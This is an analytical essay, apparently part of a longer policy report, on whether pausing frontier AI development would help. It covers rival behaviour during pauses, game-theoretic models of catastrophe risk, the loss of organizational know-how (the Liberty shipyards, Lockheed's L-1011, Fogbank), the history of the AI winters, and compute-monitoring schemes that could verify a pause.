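|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, with capability compute moved to safety research | 29% | 10% |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 41% | 31% |
| More compute for safety research, taken from customers | 57% | 16% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 18% |
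| Only older models may help with capability research | 87% | 36% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 47% |

The last two rules slow the leader mostly near the end, which gives the follower time to draw almost level. The world then has two very dangerous programs running at once instead of one. The minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period. The pause that moves compute into safety research does best, but it uses up the entire lead, and the leader has to restart when the follower catches up.

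These results depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If the follower's program instead continues to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 99% without a rule and still 94% with the pause. In that case, the leader's restraint achieves little unless it also makes the follower safer. The 94% would fall to 62% if the follower did safety research at the leader's normal rate, and to 47% if it kept its slower rate but adopted half of what the leader learned. Publishing the safety research that a pause makes possible could therefore do more good than the pause itself.

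### When one side's restraint invites the other's

The first step of the displacement argument, that others will carry on, treats their decision as fixed, but Carlsmith gives an example in which it isn't. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. One country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world is somewhere between the one it would have led and the one its rival would have led.

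Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at *r*, and a shared world halfway between 1 and *r*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2, so holding back is better when *r* is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × *r*, and joining an even race is always better.

Each country therefore does best to copy the other, so the situation is stable whether both race or both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Carlsmith contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a country can cause a race by assuming its rival will race, and visible restraint may be enough to prevent one.

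Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country that advances alone adds only 10 percentage points of risk and may gain control of the technology, so it is tempted to cheat. How long an agreement can hold therefore depends on monitoring. In Carlsmith's example, advancing alone adds 40 points. Whether one country's restraint leads others to hold back may therefore depend on how dangerous each government thinks winning the race would be.

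Carlsmith admits that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever others do. Nobody has published good evidence on whether China's government believes in it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would find out by negotiating. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he wants American companies to resume, but as slowly as they can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees a pause by one country mainly as a way to get an agreement.

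Companies face the same choice. In June 2026 Anthropic floated a mechanism to slow or pause development worldwide, but according to Scientific American it said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse. In a stag hunt, companies that all wait for the others to stop end up racing, even though they would all prefer to stop. Anthropic's November delay is a better signal because it did not depend on anyone else, although outsiders cannot check how long it lasted.

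### What rivals did during the 2026 pauses

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day halt to training. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pretraining its next model.

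None of this shows that the pauses caused the releases. Companies spend months training and testing a model, so Google must have started work on at least the first Gemini 4 models before OpenAI's September halt. Showing displacement would require evidence that rivals did more than they had planned, such as starting a training run early or buying extra chips.

There is better evidence that a company loses part of its lead when it holds back. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding its model Mythos earlier in the year. This is his own estimate, and it makes Anthropic look cautious, which the company wants. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and companies are reluctant to tell investors that.

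It is less clear whether customers would also leave. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American companies but doubts that their lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese ones. Customers can switch more easily between companies within the United States.

### A restriction whose effects economists measured

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. American scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money, and scientists abroad could continue under their own countries' rules. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect on American research by tracking papers that cited the field's founding discoveries.

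"Growing Stem Cells" estimated that after the United States limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards, even though the limits stayed in force until 2009. Researchers at elite American universities and Americans working with foreign partners drove the recovery.

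A country can therefore lose ground quickly and regain much of it within a few years. But the recovery in stem-cell research depended on money from other sources, which the policy allowed. A pause that banned frontier training would leave American companies no such alternative. Stem-cell scientists could also read what foreign laboratories published, whereas leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. A delay of two or three years, though tolerable in stem-cell research, is several times as long as the American lead in AI.

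The study also does not show that the work moved to less cautious countries, since a country that allows research may still regulate it strictly. Britain, for example, allowed research on new cell lines but required a license from a regulator.

### What a developer can regain

A leader that pauses keeps part of its lead if it resumes before the follower catches up. AI Futures Project relies on this when it says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The United States would have to notice the threat in time, which is difficult if China hides its best models, and companies would need chips and staff ready to resume work.

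A developer that loses the lead can also regain it. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits 36 months while the follower advances and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, only 3.6 months later, because its compute has grown 64-fold during the wait, making its research eight times as fast, and because the follower no longer has anyone to copy. Such an extremely fast restart may be dangerous. It also requires the enormous compute advantage of Gan's main example. A company overtaken by an equal could regain its place only by outspending the rival, finding a better method or waiting for the rival to have a setback.

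A pause gives up the lead for good if a rival moves ahead and then prevents anyone from catching up. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian country could gain permanent military and economic dominance this way, and thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. If the contest lasts for decades, losing a few months now matters much less.

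Better security can make the lead last longer. In Gan's main example, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its access to chips, extends the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends protecting secrets and preserving the advantage in compute.

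Some of this security work can happen within a short pause. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods. Protection against a determined foreign government would take longer. Security also protects only what is still secret, so it cannot recover a model that a rival has already copied.

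## Whether halted programs lose their expertise

A developer that wants to recover its position after a pause needs people who still know how to train a frontier model. Code can be stored indefinitely, but people take other jobs, forget things and retire. If a company loses its know-how during a long pause, it will not regain it immediately when the pause ends.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

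Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams have but have not fully written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy because they can put it into words or symbols.

The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, retells a story from the early textile industry. Moses Brown of New England had a spinning machine based on Richard Arkwright's English design, but he did not know how to operate it, and it had flaws. He could not start production until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, arrived and fixed it. Written instructions can fail for similar reasons. Their writers leave out what every colleague already knows, and sometimes nobody realizes that a detail matters.

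MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of nuclear weapons programs and the recollections of weapons designers. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, and that building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

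One piece of evidence is that the first designers badly misjudged the job. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

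Later programs also took years, even with help. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of that bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still took almost six years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. These dates are weak evidence about how long design took, though, because both countries also had to build the plants that made their plutonium.

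There is also evidence that later designers have an easier task, since they know a bomb is possible and roughly how it works. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory in California tested whether a small nation could design a weapon. In the 1960s the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them access only to unclassified information. Within three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, and the engineering was what had surprised the physicists at Los Alamos.

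An AI company would restart with more than those three physicists had, because it would still have working models from before the pause. A pause is therefore unlikely to uninvent frontier AI, but it could still make the next model slower and more expensive to build.

### How fast organizations forget

Workers usually need less time to build each ship or aircraft as they gain experience. If they need more time after a slowdown, the organization may have lost some of its knowledge. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple looked for this effect in data from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. According to a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut, they found that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge each month.

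In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) reexamined the shipyards using better data from the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied the L-1011, an airliner Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labor needed per plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first had taken. It then rose, although ordinary learning theory predicts it should have kept falling. Output had varied between four and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. A union agreement made the loss of experience worse, because one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

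Benkard explained the rise by letting experience fade:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes finished last month

The 0.96 is his estimate from the data. The table shows how much experience the various estimates would leave if production stopped completely.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 3% | Almost nothing |
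| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 14% | Almost nothing |
| Shipyards, Thompson as Hidalgo reports him, high | 6% | 48% | 2% |
| L-1011, Benkard | 4% | 61% | 9% |
| Shipyards, Thompson as Hidalgo reports him, low | 3% | 69% | 16% |
| Shipyards, Thompson's lowest possibility | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Productivity does not fall in proportion to lost experience. Benkard found that doubling experience cut the labor needed for a plane by 35% to 40%. At that rate, the first plane after a one-year halt would take about 40% more labor than the last one before it. After a five-year halt, it would take roughly five or six times as much, almost as much as when Lockheed began production.

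Rebuilding experience would take longer than losing it. Suppose a factory produces at a steady rate for many years, stops for one year, then resumes at the same rate. Under Benkard's formula, it would have only 76% of its former experience a year after restarting, and would take almost three years from the restart to reach 90%. The formula probably overstates the recovery time, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

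Benkard's estimate may also be too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas rose slightly around strikes and then quickly returned to normal. Managers had kept working on the production line during the strikes, which may have preserved what the organization knew. The three economists concluded that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had estimated, and that parts shortages and other disruptions explained much of the cost increase Benkard had attributed to it. However, they lacked Lockheed's data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

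How much an organization forgets depends partly on whether its people stay. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) used records of individual paramedics on ambulance runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 to separate the effect of staff turnover from that of fading individual skills. Turnover caused about twice as much forgetting. If the same were true of AI companies, a company that kept all its staff through a pause would avoid about two-thirds of the loss.

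How much skill people lose also depends on the kind of work. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) is a laboratory study of how people lose skills when they stop practicing. People tend to forget procedures with many steps much more than continuous skills such as steering. Training a frontier model involves some fixed procedures, but much of the work is deciding what to try next, and none of these studies measured how quickly people lose that kind of judgment.

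### Recovering Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. A facility at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until warhead production ended in 1989, and the government later closed that facility. By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

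The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of how the plant made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with expertise in producing it had retired or left. The NNSA had recognized this as a major risk from the beginning and planned to build a new production facility early enough to practice, test the process in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new facility was late, and the NNSA did not carry out the rest of its plan effectively.

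The auditors put the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at one year or more. The NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, about eight years after it identified the problem.

The Los Alamos laboratory later explained part of the difficulty. Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the new material was not consistently good enough. They eventually found that the final product needed an impurity from one of the original ingredients, and modern cleaning methods removed that impurity. The workers of the 1980s had not known they depended on it, so they could not have written it down, and rehiring all of them might not have solved the problem immediately.

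The loss of Fogbank was reversible by the usual tests. The agency that lost the capability restored it, and $69 million is a small sum for a nuclear weapons program. But the NNSA had samples of the old material to compare with the new, and it could wait for its engineers to solve the problem. A year's delay would matter much more to an AI company whose nearest rival is a few months behind.

### What an AI company would have to recover

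An AI company that stopped training would still have its code, training data, model weights and logs of earlier runs, so repeating its last training run might be fairly easy. After a long pause, however, the company would want to do a much larger run on new chips, and its records would describe a system it no longer planned to build.

Much of the remaining knowledge is judgment about experiments. A team that has often seen methods work in small models and fail in large ones may recognize a doubtful result sooner than a new team with the same logs. The logs record which experiments the old team ran, but may not include its reasons for rejecting others without trying them.

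Running a large cluster also takes skill, because chips and network connections often fail. Meta's accounts of two training runs suggest that software is taking over some of this work. Meta trained OPT-175B, which it released in 2022, on about 1,000 chips, and hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, but software handled all but three of them without significant help from engineers.

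Knowledge built into technology lasts longer than knowledge held by people, as kingcnut notes, but technology cannot respond to new problems as people can. Software that restarts a failed job will still work after a three-year pause if the company uses the same chips, but if it uses new ones, someone will have to find out how they fail.

AI systems may change this, since a model's knowledge doesn't fade in storage. If models write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei has claimed, they could also explain that code to new employees after a pause. This would help least with the judgments that only people had been making, and it would require rules that let companies use models for AI research, a use that some of AI Futures Project's drafts would restrict. Engineers who have left most of the coding to AI may have had less practice themselves, so a company that lost the use of its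 models could find that its staff knew less than it had assumed.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much know-how AI systems now hold. Researchers could run a test like the Nth Country Experiment, giving engineers who have never trained a large model the code and logs from an old run and a strong AI assistant, then measuring how long they take to match an experienced team.

The history of AI companies shows that a small experienced group can rebuild a great deal. In 2021 several researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which released its first Claude model two years later. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and released its first chatbot that November. Neither company started with its competitors' code or weights, but both had experienced staff, the published research and a lot of money from investors.

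A company that lost its team during a pause could try to rebuild it, as long as experienced people were still available. If only one company paused, many of its former employees would probably be working for rivals. Their skills would stay fresh, though the company might have to pay a lot to rehire them. In a worldwide pause, no laboratory would be training frontier models, so the skills would fade everywhere. Some people would also leave the field, as researchers did during the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s.

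Losing veterans hurts an organization less when technology is changing quickly because, as David and Brachet point out, new technology makes existing experience less valuable. Three years of new chips and training methods would make some of what an AI team knew obsolete even if the team stayed together.

### Keeping experts on related work

A company can slow forgetting by giving its experts similar work. Lockheed built several versions of the L-1011, and Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to a noticeably different one. If an AI company moved its whole training team to work that overlapped as much with frontier training, it would keep 88% of its experience after one year and 73% after five by Benkard's formula, compared with 61% and 9% if the team did nothing. The real overlap could be much higher or lower. Small training runs probably preserve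 more of the relevant skills than serving customers does.

American nuclear weapons scientists have had to do something similar since 1992, when the United States stopped testing. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) described how they turned to simulated tests and data from the 1950s and 1960s, while trying to train successors to maintain weapons that nobody could test. They were so unsure of their understanding that even replacing the epoxy in an old weapon could frighten a design team. AI researchers would be in much the same position during a pause if a government stopped all experiments, but they would be better off if they could still run experiments on existing models.

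Safety teams can dissolve too, even without a pause. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic to do similar work, so the field kept his expertise.

A pause could strengthen such teams if companies moved people into them, as Anthropic has been doing during its delay. A long pause could also weaken them if a company lost revenue and cut its research staff, including people who knew how its models had misbehaved. Newcomers could read reports of those incidents but might not recognize the early signs of a similar problem.

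### A slower but less reversible restart

Lost expertise makes a pause harder to reverse, but it also makes an abrupt restart less likely. A company with 15 times as much compute as before could not use it well if it first had to rebuild the team that ran its largest training runs. Critics who warn about both lost expertise and a sudden jump in capability therefore have to account for the lost expertise when they estimate the jump. Supporters of a pause who rely on lost expertise to slow the restart can't also claim that companies will easily pick up where they left off.

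Relying on lost expertise is also a poor way to control a restart. Nobody can predict how long a company will need to recover it, and a new team might be able to train a powerful model before it understood how to test one. Countries that obeyed the rules would lose more expertise each year, while a country that secretly kept its researchers training large models would lose little.

A government that wants to be able to end a pause quickly could pay companies to keep their teams together and allow small training runs. It would then need other ways to prevent an abrupt restart, such as raising the compute limit in steps. This would cost more than letting the teams break up, but officials could adjust a compute limit as circumstances changed, which they could not do with the amount of expertise lost.

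Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence have the opposite interest. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that make disarmament harder to reverse. By the same reasoning, supporters of a ban might want frontier training teams to break up, and would have little reason to fund work that preserves those teams' skills.

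## How AI research resumed after the AI winters

AI researchers have lost much of their funding several times, and each time some of them kept working until it returned. These AI winters show where knowledge goes when a field shrinks and how long the field takes to recover. They happened because governments and investors stopped believing that the research would soon be useful. Nobody banned it, so the winters differ from the pauses people now propose.

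### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American agencies paid researchers to make computers translate, mostly from Russian. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to review the results. In *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of its 1966 report, the committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee had concluded that nobody had yet produced, or was about to produce, a machine translation of general scientific text.

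According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some 20 years and made interest in the field almost shameful. Nelson described only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

Some customers still wanted translations. The US Air Force used its existing machine until 1970, then replaced it with one running SYSTRAN, a program by Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown's system. Khlyustova notes in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* that the pessimism affected mainly the United States. The European Commission began using SYSTRAN too in the mid-1970s. Research funding took two decades to recover, but SYSTRAN preserved the know-how.

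### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical survey of the field by the eminent applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He was new to the subject and offered only a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory, the most important in the country. Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on the workings of the brain, but opposed ambitious projects to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. Large-scale British funding returned about ten years later with the Alvey program.

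In the United States, Congress increasingly required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use. In 1973 it applied this rule to the department's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA). Until then, the agency had given a few favored laboratories generous grants without asking for specific results. After the cuts, some researchers moved to other kinds of AI. Peter Hart, for example, had worked on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. When the agency's funding for it ran out, he turned to programs that imitate human experts, and he later helped found a company that sold them.

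Haigh doubts that the field as a whole had a winter in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, grew from about 600 members in 1969 to 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suspects that the 1970s seem bleak because the cuts hurt the most famous laboratories, whose researchers and graduates wrote the memoirs.

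Joining a group costs much less than running a laboratory, so these figures measure interest better than they measure research. But they show that a field can grow while its leading laboratories lose money. A pause could have a similar effect if it stopped a few frontier companies and left thousands of people free to work on smaller models. Those people would continue AI research, although few of them would know how to train a frontier model.

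### The collapse of the late 1980s

The programs Hart turned to, called expert systems, apply rules that engineers collect from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and claimed that this program and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. Other companies rushed to buy expert systems, and start-ups sold them workstations built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language.

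The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and at the end of that year DARPA gave up its main project to build a self-driving military vehicle. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. The damage spread beyond the start-ups because, as Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research*, commercial busts in AI also reduce research funding.

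Haigh calls the following two decades the real AI winter. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But this measure exaggerates the decline, because many researchers stopped using the name. Drew McDermott of Yale had predicted this in 1984, when he imagined a crash in which everybody hurriedly renamed their projects. Neural network researchers called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. DARPA's vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University provided a foundation for later self-driving cars. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

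### How far work on neural networks stopped

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early kind, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn certain simple rules, such as "exclusive or", which means answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with more layers can represent this rule, but nobody then had a reliable way to train one.

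Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed these limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They proved results only for single-layer machines, but added an "intuitive judgement" that extending the idea to more layers would be "sterile". In the popular story, this book ended research in the field.

Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that much of the field had left before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several layers, then switched to other engineering problems in the mid-1960s. A group at SRI moved to robots when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued, and was working on a machine that could see, hear and speak when he died in a boating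 accident in 1971, but by then he had lost most of his grants. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the earlier departures, since researchers already knew many of their arguments by the mid-1960s.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people came to regard the book *Perceptrons* as proof against all neural networks because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was becoming established. Symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, already had ARPA's support and the best access to computers, so funders could abandon neural networks without abandoning AI.

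Work on neural networks never stopped completely. Olazaran names 12 researchers who continued it in the 1970s, and says his list is incomplete. They included Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. Europe had a larger share of the work than before, and many of these researchers presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Meanwhile, engineers used the learning rule that Widrow had developed with a student to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to speed up modems.

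### The revival of the 1980s

Research on neural networks revived when researchers adopted back-propagation, a method that could train networks with several layers. It starts from the error in the network's answer, works backwards to estimate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts the connections accordingly. Paul Werbos had described the core of the method in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

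This delay may be the greatest harm the interruption caused. One of Rumelhart's networks learned "exclusive or" in 2,232 training steps, which a computer of the late 1960s could have completed within minutes. Researchers therefore had enough computing power for such small problems but lacked the method. With more researchers, the field might have found or noticed it sooner, but Widrow's group had looked hard for such a method in the 1960s without success.

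The field then grew quickly. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that it expanded from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. An early meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, a conference in 1987 had 1,500, and its successor in 1988 had 2,200. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, three-quarters had entered the field since 1984, most of them from electrical engineering, physics or computer science.

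At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had already done something similar in 1963. Widrow was in the audience, but nobody recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. People then wanted to hear about the early days. He went back to neural networks and directed a study of them for DARPA.

Factory estimates of forgetting imply that an organization that stopped work in 1969 would have lost almost all its experience by 1986. But neural network researchers mostly needed ideas, which survived in papers and in the memories of a few veterans. Newcomers could also learn quickly because the systems were small. NETtalk, a well-known network that learned to pronounce English text, had 309 units and trained in about 12 hours on one computer. Scientists who joined a frontier company after a long pause would have to learn to run a far larger system.

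Funding returned more slowly than researchers did. The DARPA study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million program, but the agency approved only $33 million over 28 months.

### Whether 2012 was a hardware overhang

Neural networks lost favor again in the 1990s, when other methods often did as well on the small datasets then available and were easier to analyze. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs still built networks that read handwriting, and banks used them to process checks. From 2004 a Canadian research institute supported a small program under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto.

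In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition competition. They had trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards designed for video games. Each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Within a few years most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

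Gamers had paid for years of improvement in graphics chips, which happen to be good at the calculations neural networks need, but AI researchers had barely used them. The situation resembled a hardware overhang, though not the kind a pause would create, because no restriction had kept anyone from using the chips. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's creators, estimated that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, computing would have been about 160,000 times cheaper in 2012 than in 1986. This history shows that chips can improve for other buyers while a line of AI research is out of favor.

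Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck the hardware lottery in her 2020 essay of that name. She argues that an approach can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. For decades, existing hardware suited neural networks poorly. Several of the machines built in the 1960s stored connection strengths in analog form, just before digital computers replaced analog ones for most purposes. Digital computers of that era carried out one step at a time, which suited symbolic programs much better than networks whose units all work at once.

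If Hooker is right, more funding in the 1970s might have achieved little. A commenter on LessWrong's *the perceptron controversy* similarly argues that large networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. The long interruption may therefore have delayed the 2012 result by much less time than it lasted. If so, the field eventually returned to the path it would have followed anyway, although its researchers could not recover the years they spent without funding.

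AlexNet needed more than better chips. In 2007, Nvidia released software that made its graphics chips much easier to program for scientific work. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that the competition used. They relied on pictures people had put on the internet and on online workers to label them. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet on about 1.2 million of these photographs, using recent methods that made large networks faster to train and less likely to memorize their examples.

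Researchers also took up the spare compute gradually. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards of a kind that gamers owned by the millions. Training runs then grew over many years as companies became willing to buy more chips and learned to make thousands of them work together. So 2012 is not a clear example of the sudden jump that some critics expect after a pause. But in 2012 few people believed in neural networks, and nobody had data centers ready for them. After a pause, frontier companies would already have the software, the data centers and the belief that larger models work better, so they could put spare chips to use much faster.

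### Why a pause might end differently

Researchers leave during an AI winter partly because they lose faith in the work. During a pause, many would still expect frontier training to resume and succeed, so more of them might stay close to the field. But researchers who kept their faith during a winter were free to continue, as Grossberg and Kohonen did with neural networks throughout the 1970s, whereas a strict pause would stop even the most determined company from training its next frontier model.

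Scale also limits the comparison. A professor with one computer could keep up with the best work on neural networks in the 1970s. One person with one computer can't preserve all the skills needed to train a frontier model, because the work takes a large team and thousands of chips.

In the early 1980s, competition between governments ended the AI funding shortage of the 1970s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year, $850 million computing program with an emphasis on AI, in October 1981. By 1983, Britain had launched the Alvey program and DARPA had started its Strategic Computing Initiative. Fear of a rival restored funding in about two years, after a decade of ordinary lobbying had failed to do so. The Japanese project later fell short of its goals, so the threat did not have to be real to restore funding. A government that ended an AI pause because it feared a rival might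 restore funding even faster, since it would already know what frontier models can do, whereas governments in the 1980s did not know whether the systems they wanted could be built.

Commercial demand for AI was also much weaker then. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also grew from university and industrial prototypes into products in this period. Oracle and other database companies found lasting customers, while most buyers of expert systems could not use them well enough to justify the cost. Frontier AI companies now earn billions of dollars from existing models. They could probably afford to keep most of their engineers through a pause of a year or two if customers kept paying for models that had stopped improving.

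## Whether the monitoring built for a pause outlasts it

When funding returned after an AI winter, researchers could resume work immediately because no authority had stopped them. Governments enforcing a pause would need a monitoring regime, with chip counts, inspections, auditors and legal powers to check compliance. Lifting the pause would let companies train again, but it would not by itself end the monitoring.

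### What a verified pause would build

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation a training run may use. To check compliance, governments would track AI chips and monitor any site with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. They would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI systems.

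*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build some of the limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a set amount of calculation, need a license that expires, exchange data only with a fixed group of other chips, or run only approved models. A global register would record where chips go, sellers would have to check who their customers are, and governments would cap production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

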